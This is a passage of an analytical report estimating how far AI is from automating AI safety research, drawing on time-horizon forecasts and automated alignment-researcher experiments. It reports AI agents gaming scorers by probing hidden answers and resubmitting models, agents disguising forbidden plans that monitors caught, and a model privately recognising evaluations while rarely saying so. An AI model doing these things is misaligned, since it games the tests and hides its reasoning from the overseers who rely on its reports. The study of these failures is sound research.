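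METR has also tried a measure for open-ended research, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which AI and people buy the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors spent about $2,500 of labour for each 1% gain in speed. Six models started from a highly optimised record and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Their expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300. At the assumed wage of $150 an hour, the top figure equals 22 hours of human work. The best models made real gains of 1% to 1.5%, but people were still cheaper for larger gains on this mature research problem.

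In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt estimated that by March 2026 AI had a 50% horizon of a month to several years on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. This was about 20 times METR's figure, and he had expected it to be 4 times. On such tasks, the AI can write its own tests and keep improving its program against them, so an early mistake rarely ruins the project. He thought the 90% horizon was much shorter and expected it to be hours or days at the end of 2026.

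If a horizon of a working year were enough to automate research, AI might already have closed the gap for this kind of work. Yet Greenblatt put the chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at about 26%. Most of that research needs either expensive experiments or judgement, and he thinks judgement improves substantially more slowly than general ability to carry out tasks. He suggests that outside heavily trained domains, judgement depends mostly on pre-training, which advances perhaps two to three times more slowly than AI overall. If so, a target that looks 2.8 OOMs away on clean tasks would be 5.6 to 8.4 OOMs away for judgement, even if both started at the same level.

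### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, builds METR's data into a larger model. Its first milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* and the discussion below it explain how the model gets there:

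1. It matches the horizon of each past system to an estimate of effective compute at the time, leaving out any speed-up from AI.
2. It extends this relation until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder. The effective compute at that point is the requirement.
3. It draws an S-shaped curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do, which reaches full automation at the requirement. Today's estimated coding speed-up fixes the rest of the curve.
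4. It feeds the automated coding back into research, so that effective compute grows faster.

The curve in the third step is a logistic function:

share = 1 / (1 + e^(−k × (log effective compute − midpoint)))

The curve's shape matters for Cirstea's target. If AI is 50 times faster than people, then by Amdahl's law it must do 68% of the work for a threefold speed-up and 98.6% for a thirtyfold one. Starting from 20%, the threefold target is 61% of the way to the thirtyfold one on the straight line used in GATE, but only 38% of the way on a logistic curve. The last few per cent take a lot of effective compute because the logistic curve flattens near the top. The model uses this curve for coding, and applying it to safety research is only illustrative.

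Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, originally used three years at 80% success. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he cut this to one year in April because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The change removes 1.6 doublings, or 0.6 OOM at four months per doubling. The same update shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland, and Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One commenter on the original model thought that even three years was far more than needed to automate enough coding to make experiments and judgement the bottleneck. In the same discussion, one participant defended a setting of about 125 years as an allowance for the unwritten knowledge that real jobs need.

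The shape of the trend can matter even more than the target. The group prefers a superexponential curve, on which each doubling takes less effective compute than the one before. If the first doubling takes d OOMs and each later one takes r times as much as its predecessor, n doublings take

d × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table shows what this does to an 80% horizon that starts at 4 hours, with d = 0.4 (again, as an illustration).

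| Target horizon | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 0.95 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 3 working years | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 125 working years | 6.4 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Any length at all | no limit | 8.0 | 4.0 |

With r = 0.9, every horizon, however long, is less than 4 OOMs away. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the group's 2025 model on these grounds. The model assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last, and such a curve reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The conclusion then depends more on the assumed shape of the curve than on METR's data.

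Kokotajlo's argument for a superexponential trend is theoretical. If AI eventually beats people at tasks of every length, its time horizon must become infinite, which an exponential never does. The trend must therefore bend or jump at some point, but the argument doesn't show whether it has begun to, or how sharply it will. METR found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, which does reach infinity in finite time. Greenblatt believes that progress has become superexponential on tasks that are easy to verify, because a system that keeps noticing and repairing its mistakes can keep working indefinitely. But Kokotajlo leaned against interpreting the faster trend since 2024 as superexponential, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and a one-off expansion of reinforcement learning could explain it. In his December 2025 settings, replacing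 the superexponential with an exponential delayed the predicted arrival of the automated coder by five years.

The model's second stage, after coding, covers research taste, meaning skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model measures taste by the value a researcher gets from each experiment, set at 1 for a median researcher and 3.7 for one at the 99.9th percentile. AI's taste rises as a power of effective compute. When it matches the best human researcher's, AI reaches the superhuman AI researcher milestone, at which point human AI researchers are obsolete. This milestone fits what Cirstea meant by replacing safety researchers much better than the automated coder does. The evidence for it is much weaker, though, because the group estimated how fast taste improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range on other measures.

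Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) that the horizon method "has huge weaknesses", citing the unclear target and the disputed curve. They added two other ways to set the requirement. One uses revenue, and the other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the speed-up that AI gives software engineers. The coding method extrapolates uplift minus 1, so no speed-up counts as zero. In a hypothetical case where uplift rises from 1.5 to 10, uplift minus 1 rises from 0.5 to 9, which is 4.2 doublings. This method avoids converting hours into usefulness, but it needs good measurements of uplift. METR considered the staff polls it saw at Anthropic, with answers as high as 12-fold, very weak evidence.

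METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its findings. On Anthropic's index of test results, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration came from AI. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their forecast sharply in November. Their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given even odds of one arriving before 2029.

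This update rests on limited evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the real improvement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who said the study "is missing too much", and reports that Cotra, who works at METR, called for far more and better evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration, but METR says it is confident that faster growth in compute does not explain much of it.

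METR's finding, even if it is right, is about the speed of progress, and it may make the measured gap larger. If effective compute now grows by 2.4 OOMs a year instead of 1.2, each 3.6-month doubling of the time horizon takes 0.72 OOM, and the gap between a 40-hour horizon and a working year becomes 4.1 OOMs instead of 2.0. The estimated date stays the same because the gap and the growth rate both double.

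### Human ability gained per OOM

Greenblatt has proposed a rule that doesn't use task lengths. In his essay for Redwood Research on the value of ten times more effective compute, he guessed that each OOM raises AI by about 1 to 1.2 standard deviations (SDs) of ability within a human profession, while also allowing three times as many copies running 1.25 times as fast. One SD takes a median professional to the 84th percentile, and two take them to the 98th. He collected several kinds of evidence:

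| Comparison | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on exams | about 1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 on programming and mathematics contests | about 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero during training | 2 to 4 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2 to 6 |

The exam gains ranged from 0.5 SD on the SAT to 1.9 on AP calculus and averaged 1.2 over the five results he lists. Dividing that average by his estimate of 1 to 1.5 OOMs between the two models gives 0.8 to 1.2 SD per OOM. He read the AlphaGo Zero figure off a graph of one training run, and he notes that progress in Go through the human range was slower in practice. He says the error bars on the whole rule are huge.

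The rule requires a starting point and a target on the human scale. In Greenblatt's example, the median employee of an AI company is 1.5 SDs above the middle of a field of two million people, and the best few researchers are 4.5 SDs above it. If today's AI were as good a safety researcher as that median employee, the remaining 3 SDs would take 2.5 to 3 OOMs. They would take 6 OOMs at 0.5 SD per OOM, and 0.75 at 4 SDs per OOM.

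He also offers a rank-based version, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank in the profession 20-fold. Moving from about 134,000th to 7th, the same distance, takes 3.3 OOMs. He suspects rank is the better guide near the top of the human range, where the SD rule probably overestimates the pace of progress.

Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, both versions treat ability as a single number, but a system may rank near the top of the field at writing large programs and below the median at designing useful evaluations. By this rule, each standard deviation of error in the starting point changes the gap by about an order of magnitude.

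## What AI systems have done in safety research so far

All the estimates above are based on proxies for research ability, such as text prediction, brain size or programming tasks. In 2026 several teams tested research ability directly by giving AI research problems to AI agents, which are models that plan their own work, write and run programs, and act on the results. Anthropic and its fellowship programme ran most of the experiments on safety problems, so the company was largely testing its own products.

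### Learning from a weaker supervisor

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are smarter than they are. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, using two models. The weaker model labels training examples and makes some mistakes. The aim is to train the stronger one on those labels so that it does as well as it would have done with correct labels. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

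PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the weak model's score, "student" is the strong model's score after training on the weak model's labels, and "ceiling" is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If these scores were 60%, 70% and 80%, the PGR would be 0.5.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced the work in April 2026 in *Automated Alignment Researchers*. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results, and shared findings and code with each other. Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents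 reached 0.97 within five days. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in total, or $22 per agent-hour, including computing.

The difference is large, but it doesn't measure a speed-up. The two people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. If the people worked eight hours a day, they put in a total of 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' hours. The agents could also submit their predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune their methods to the test. Some tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking if the score rose. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted these tricks, and they recommend testing every idea from such agents on entirely new data.

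In the researchers' own tests, the best method also worked on mathematics and programming tasks, but another worked only on mathematics. They then tried one of the top methods, though not the best, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly and don't see a fundamental limit, but there is no evidence yet that any of these discoveries helps a production model.

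People also chose the problem, the measure and the data, and gave each agent a different rough starting direction. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few familiar ideas and progressed more slowly. But the agents did worse when given a fixed workflow, and they succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

### Ten alignment failures

In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that retrains models to reduce safety failures such as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported a similar experiment on ten failures. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a training method that would correct it in a small open model.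 Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or use test data, and a monitor read their code before each run.

A new method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. The study combines the scores from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. A method scores zero overall if any benchmark shows no improvement, or if it significantly harms the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

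The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they also persisted in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues paid 28 safety researchers $150 an hour to spend up to eight hours each proposing a method. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of safety experience, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The scores in the next table come from charts in an earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The human scores include ideas that failed the check for harm to other abilities.

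| Failure | Best agent method | Best human score | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 96% | 0% | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 68% | 6 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 15% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks (tricks that get around safeguards) | 67% | 10% | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 0% | 4 |
| Power seeking | 41% | 23% | 1 |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 12% | 4 |

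On average, the agents passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so five of them reached that point for about $130, not counting the chips used for training.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, while the agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the best would look about 8 points better than it was. An error of that size would hardly matter for jailbreaks, but it could account for more than half the difference on deception. Anthropic's summary gives a much larger difference for deception, 85% for the agents against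 20% for the humans. The 20% seems to be the average score of the human ideas, since the best one did far better.

The agents' ideas were mostly not new. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on one published approach, and on power seeking, 95% used the same general technique. In a single sycophancy run without the survey of earlier research that the agents normally read first, the score was nearly nine points lower. Their advantage came from trying known methods quickly, adjusting them and keeping what worked.

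Chen and colleagues also ran the agents 30 times starting from a human idea and 30 times without one. The human ideas made no difference, and neither did giving each of five agents a different one. Wen and colleagues, in contrast, found that assigned directions helped a lot. The newer agents ran on a better model and began with the literature survey, and either could explain the conflict.

Another experiment is closer to the work safety researchers at a company would want AI to do. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the distance to a perfect score on the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that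 produced these scores, while Anthropic's full training must address far more than ten failures. Chen and colleagues say that the result doesn't apply to alignment as a whole.

The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it disguised a forbidden plan or built training data that imitated the test. None of these attempts became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

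People chose the ten failures, found and validated the benchmarks, and decided which side effects would disqualify a method. The agents therefore started after people had turned vague concerns into measurable problems. The paper's title changed between versions from "Can Reliably Mitigate" to "Can Mitigate Well-characterized", and the new wording fits the evidence better.

### Open-ended questions

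Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents without a numerical target. They gave agents the central questions of two good papers that were not yet public, both submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Each paper's original authors graded the agents' work as they would a conference submission. The first paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how well people can control them. The second was about detecting when data in tables no longer resemble the data a model learned from, which is more a general machine-learning problem than a safety one.

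The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model usage, extra compute for experiments and full web access. The original authors scored the paper on personas 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The engineering went well. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty servers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

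The agents made poor research decisions. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had started with, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other saw six ideas fail within 14 hours, concluded that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist, and spent the rest of the time defending that conclusion. The human reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents regularly asked another AI to review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

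Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. That agent found a more realistic dataset but had nearly all the same weaknesses. It also used up its $3,000 in just over two days, spending most of it on trying out hypotheses and little on testing its best one.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the drafts and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which they disclose as a possible bias. Six days is much less than the months the human authors spent. But the reviewers objected mainly to the choice of experiments and the reasoning, and the agents stopped with money left, so more time would probably not have fixed these problems.

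Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the main experiments by Chen and colleagues, outscored experienced researchers on one kind of safety research but fell well short of publishable work on another. The amount of effective compute AI needs to do safety research therefore depends on the kind of work.

### Why a clear score makes such a difference

A reliable score lets an agent succeed by trying many things, even if most of them are bad. If each idea has a probability q of working, the chance that at least one of n ideas works is

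1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 2% and 150 attempts, this is 95%. The agent doesn't need to know in advance which idea is good, because the score picks it out. An agent that has to bet a whole project on one such idea succeeds 2% of the time. (The 2% is an invented figure.)

Long experiments also reduce the chance of success. In 48 hours, five agents can complete hundreds of half-hour training runs but only five two-day runs, and with five attempts the chance of success falls to about 10%. Chen and colleagues expect this to become a problem because some of the worst failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. They also point out that new or rare failures have no benchmarks.

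A reviewer who is usually right can still approve mostly bad ideas. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones, and 2% of all ideas are good. Only about 16% of the approved ideas are then good. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that AI-written safety research would be even harder to review. Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers notice and leave those they miss. The remaining mistakes may not look like human ones, and people may be unable to evaluate some of the arguments. Systems with the same weights and training data may also make the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers. Even correct findings could then together lead to overconfidence that a system is safe.

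In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) argues that most alignment research has no good score because properties such as honesty or willingness to accept correction are hard to define. Where tests do exist, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. During tests of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, researchers who examined the model's internal activity found signs that it recognised a test in 29% of transcripts, but the model mentioned this in only about 1%. Lermen also estimates that 10,000 agents would write about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 full-time researchers could read. His is a position paper with no new experiment, but the reading problem matters for a thirtyfold speed-up, which leaves people very little time to check the work.

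Automated research in other fields has the same problem. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of automated science, finds that autonomy is more credible where a computer can run the results and check them quickly. By its standards, systems that connect every step from idea to paper still depend on people to decide whether the results are valid.

This difficulty may shrink, for several reasons. The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though they gave minor faults nearly as much weight as fatal ones. If AI can already recognise bad research, developers could use its verdicts as a training signal. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so the AI reviewers may reject everything. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI is better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will succeed, which would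 help an agent choose which ideas to test.

Wen and colleagues are more optimistic. They doubt that research needs much taste, since trying a wide enough range of ideas may substitute for it. They also think that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help to automate work that has no clear score. They expect people to shift to designing evaluations that agents can optimise without exploiting flaws in them. In METR's November study, however, METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. If people still have to turn vague questions into measurable ones, that work will limit the speed of the whole field.

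### Speed-ups in ordinary research

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* covers how much faster researchers work from day to day, which experiments on chosen tasks don't show. Its author, an interpretability researcher, estimates that progress in the latest month or two might have been 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a year earlier, and expected that better software around existing models could raise this to 3 to 5 times within 6 to 12 months. Much of the work was running many small variations of an experiment, looking at the results and running more, which agents could do with little supervision.

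Two months later the author cut the forecast to between 1.5 and 2 times. The project had moved from toy models to real ones, so experiments that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The author still thought the original forecast had been right for the earlier work, but no longer thought it applied to the project's current stage.

AI speeds up research less when experiments take longer, because it shortens the human work but not the wait. If each round of work needs one hour of human effort and one hour of waiting, and AI cuts the human effort to six minutes, the round takes 1.1 hours instead of 2, a speed-up of 1.8. If the wait is three hours, the same saving gives a speed-up of only 1.3. Researchers can do other things while they wait, unless the next step depends on the result.

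The AI companies' own figures cover AI research in general. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. The share of the company's approved code that AI wrote rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The next table compares these figures with the researcher's estimate and two results already discussed.

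| Result | What it measures | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 2 times as fast | Progress, as one safety researcher perceived it | The researcher |
| 1% to 26% | Share of research and development work | Anthropic |
| Low single digits to over 80% | Output, as a share of approved code | Anthropic |
| 23% to 46% | Success without help on research tasks of two to four hours | OpenAI |
| 1.9 times as fast | Progress on an index of test results | METR, at Anthropic |

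Only the first row is about safety research, and it is one person's impression. None of the rows compares how long similar projects take with and without AI, which is needed to measure a speed-up in Cirstea's sense.

The share of code that AI writes is the easiest figure to misread, because programming is only part of research. If programming took a third of researchers' time (an illustrative figure) and AI did 80% of it instantly, research would go about 1.4 times as fast. The speedup would be smaller if people spent time checking the code, or if AI wrote more code than they would have written themselves.

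The two companies' figures for research tasks are more relevant, but they measure work completed, not time saved. An agent that finishes a four-hour task may save four hours, or much less if someone has to explain the task carefully and check the result. The tasks that agents fail can also delay the rest of the work. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

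METR's figure of 1.9 is the only one that measures progress without relying on anyone's impression, but it comes from an index of easily verified tasks, so it is little evidence about the parts of safety research that Kirgis and colleagues tested.

### How far the results constrain the gap

For research on problems with a clear score, the effective-compute gap may already be zero or negative. Opus 4.6 was enough for the weak-to-strong problem and Opus 4.8 for the ten failures, at least with small models. The remaining obstacles are things other than effective compute, such as a shortage of good benchmarks.

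The two rejected papers give a weak lower bound for open-ended work. Chen and colleagues list Opus 4.8 at 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and GPT-6 Astra, the best system of September 2026, is at 167. At about 9 points per OOM, Opus 4.8 is about 1 OOM behind. If its failures reflect a lack of capability, this kind of research requires a more capable system than Opus 4.8. The requirement could be just above Opus 4.8's level, in which case today's best system may meet it, or many OOMs higher. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations suggests that later models haven't solved the problem, but it doesn't show how much more capable they need to be.

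Better software or more computation when the model answers could lower the effective compute requirement. In trial runs, Kirgis and colleagues got much worse writing and shallower literature reviews with the model's extended reasoning turned off, but turning it on did not fix the main weaknesses.

These experiments can't show how performance on safety research rises with effective compute, which is what Cirstea wanted to see. Wen and colleagues used Opus 4.6 and Chen and colleagues used Opus 4.8, but they worked on different problems and measured performance differently. Of the main evaluations of automated AI research that Kirgis and colleagues list, only the weak-to-strong study concerns safety, and its results come from a single model. Running several generations of models on the ten failures would give a first curve of performance against effective compute, though only for the kind of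 work that AI already does well.

The reported speed-up gives a rough starting point for the earlier straight-line estimate, which assumed that AI can already do 20% of safety research. If AI works 50 times faster than people, a speed-up of 1.5 means that it does 34% of the work, and a speed-up of 2 means 51%. The next table shows how many OOMs remain, using Davidson's best guess that going from 20% to 100% takes 4 OOMs. The figures are illustrative and refer to working time only.

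| Current speed-up | Share AI does now | To threefold | To thirtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier assumption | 20% | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 1.5 times | 34% | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 2 times | 51% | 0.9 | 2.4 |

If the researcher's impression is right and typical of the field, a threefold speed-up is about 1 to 2 OOMs away. The thirtyfold figures are much less certain. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested ran hundreds of experiments without help but couldn't tell which ones were worth running. The final gains may well therefore take more effective compute than the table implies.

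## Whether a smaller gap means fewer changes of architecture

In the same remark, Cirstea claimed that a smaller gap or a shorter timeline should come with "fewer architectural changes, all else equal". This matters for measurement because expressing the gap in today's units assumes that today's methods could reach the target. It also matters for safety work because many current methods rely on features of today's systems, above all a chain of thought that people can read. Researchers would have to redo some of that work for systems that reasoned in another form.

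### Four kinds of change

People use "architectural change" for at least four things. One is replacing a single component of the network, as when a developer swaps some attention layers (the parts of a transformer that use information from earlier tokens) for layers that need less compute. Another is a new training method, such as reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which changes how the parameters get their values. Under the definition used here, a new training method isn't a change of architecture, although commentators often call it a new paradigm.

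A different flow of computation changes the route information takes through the system. The move from LSTMs to transformers did this, because LSTMs pass a summary from token to token while transformers access all earlier tokens at once. Hidden recurrent reasoning, in which a model feeds its intermediate results back into itself as lists of numbers instead of words, would be another example. Finally, a successor to language models would not be built around predicting text.

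Cirstea's claim can hold for some of these and fail for others, mainly because they happen at such different rates.

### Changes that arrive at a steady rate

Suppose that major changes arrive at random, but at a steady average rate. Then

chance of no change = e^(−years / average years between changes)

If a major change happens every 8 years on average, the chance of no major change is 78% over 2 years and 29% over 10. The next table applies the formula to each kind of change. The intervals are invented, but their order is realistic.

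| Kind of change | Average interval | No change in 2 years | No change in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped component | 6 months | 2% | almost 0% |
| New training method | 2 years | 37% | 1% |
| Different flow of computation | 8 years | 78% | 29% |
| Successor to language models | 20 years | 90% | 61% |

On these figures, if AI reaches the target in two years, the system will probably have new components but still work much as it does today overall. If it takes ten years, the flow of computation will probably be different.

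The history of the field is weak evidence of how often the architecture changes. Since deep learning took off in 2012, language modelling has had one clear change in the flow of computation, the arrival of the transformer in 2017. At 95% confidence, one change in 14 years is compatible with an average interval of 2.5 to about 550 years. The chance of no such change in the next two years could therefore be anywhere from 45% to nearly 100%.

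New designs also take time to spread. Researchers introduced attention three years before they built the transformer around it. If the next change takes as long, any design that replaces the transformer within two years already exists as a prototype, so a forecaster with short timelines can examine the candidates.

The formula also assumes that the number of architecture changes depends on how much time passes, but it may depend on how much research is done. If so, and AI makes AI research ten times as fast, two years would contain twenty years' worth of research, and the chance of no change would drop from 78% to 8%. METR's figure for Anthropic is a much smaller speedup, with progress 1.9 times as fast on an index of test results. If research on architecture sped up by the same factor, the chance would be 62%.

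Cirstea claims that a smaller gap and a shorter timeline both mean fewer changes of architecture. If the number of changes depends on research effort rather than time, a smaller gap does mean fewer changes, because closing it takes less research, however long that research lasts. A shorter timeline means fewer changes only if it is short because the gap is small. If it is short because research is fast, the same number of changes happens sooner.

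"All else equal" has to exclude this case. The phrase holds fixed how much research is done on new designs, how fast it goes, and how willing developers are to adopt the results. That is a demanding condition for people with short timelines, since many of them expect AI to speed up AI research. The claim that a smaller gap means fewer changes of architecture is safest when a modest target makes the gap small. In any one course of events, AI triples the speed of safety research no later than it multiplies it by thirty, so at least as many changes come before the thirtyfold target as before the threefold one.

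### A small gap as evidence about current methods

There is another argument for the claim, which doesn't depend on time. If AI systems already do much of the target work, the rest is less likely to need something fundamentally different. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if current methods suffice / chance if they don't)

Someone might start with a 50% probability that current methods suffice. If the agents' success on well-defined alignment failures is three times as likely when current methods suffice as when they don't, that probability rises to 75%. If the poor research decisions that Kirgis and colleagues observed are half as likely when current methods suffice, it falls back to 60%. These ratios are invented, and people who disagree about architecture often disagree about them, but the example shows that some of the evidence on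 safety research raises the probability and some lowers it.

Only observed abilities can serve as evidence about whether a new architecture is needed. Anyone who calculates the gap by extending today's trends has already assumed that current methods can automate AI safety research, so using that gap to conclude that no new architecture is needed would be circular.

A new architecture may also be the reason a timeline is short. Suppose there is a 50% chance that current methods suffice, and that if they do, the target has a 40% chance of arriving within three years. If they don't, the target needs a new architecture and has a 10% chance of arriving that soon. Then 20% of the futures where the target arrives within three years involve a new architecture, while 60% of the other futures need one, so short timelines go with fewer changes. But if the target also had a 40% chance of arriving within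 three years when it needed a new architecture, both shares would be 50% and short timelines would no longer go with fewer changes. Cirstea's claim therefore rests on the belief that continuing with current methods is the faster route.

### The parallelism trade-off

Cirstea also had a technical reason to expect continuity, which starts from how transformers train. A transformer processes every token of a training text at the same time, so developers can spread the work over thousands of chips. The drawback is that a longer input makes the computation wider but no deeper, because each layer handles all the tokens at once and the number of layers is fixed.

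Computer scientists study such limits with circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve if their gates can also check whether enough of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ in a single forward pass if the precision of its numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, review selected results of this kind and argue that circuits are generally the right way to measure what transformers can compute.

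A simple puzzle shows what lies outside TC⁰. Five balls, A to E, sit in order in cups 1 to 5, and the task is to find ball A after a list of swaps: cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4. The order becomes CBADE, then CBEDA, then CDEBA, so ball A ends in cup 5. In one pass, a large transformer can manage three swaps, but if a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, any given transformer must get some long lists wrong, however well its developers train it. Following the moves in a chess game or predicting a computer program's output can involve the same puzzle.

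Writing down intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If the model writes the arrangement after every swap, each new line depends only on the line before it and the next swap, so one shallow pass can compute it. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that transformers can solve this puzzle with written steps but not without them, again assuming a standard conjecture.

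How much the steps help depends on their number. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out three cases for an input of n tokens, using a slightly generalised transformer:

- If the number of steps grows like the logarithm of n, the model gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to n, the model can follow any process with a fixed number of possible states, including the cups.
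- If it may grow like n², n³ or any other fixed power, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that is also a power of n.

In practice that last case may cost too much, because every written token takes another pass through the network.

Merrill and Sabharwal conjectured from their 2022 result that any architecture as easy to parallelise as the transformer will have similar limits. They called this the parallelism trade-off and described it as speculative. They also noted that their theorem concerns exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. A transformer may do well on short ones, and no theorem gives the length at which a frontier model would start to fail on research problems.

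### Why state-space models share the limit

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, looked like a way out. They carry a state, a list of numbers that sums up the text so far, from one token to the next:

new state = A × old state + B × current token

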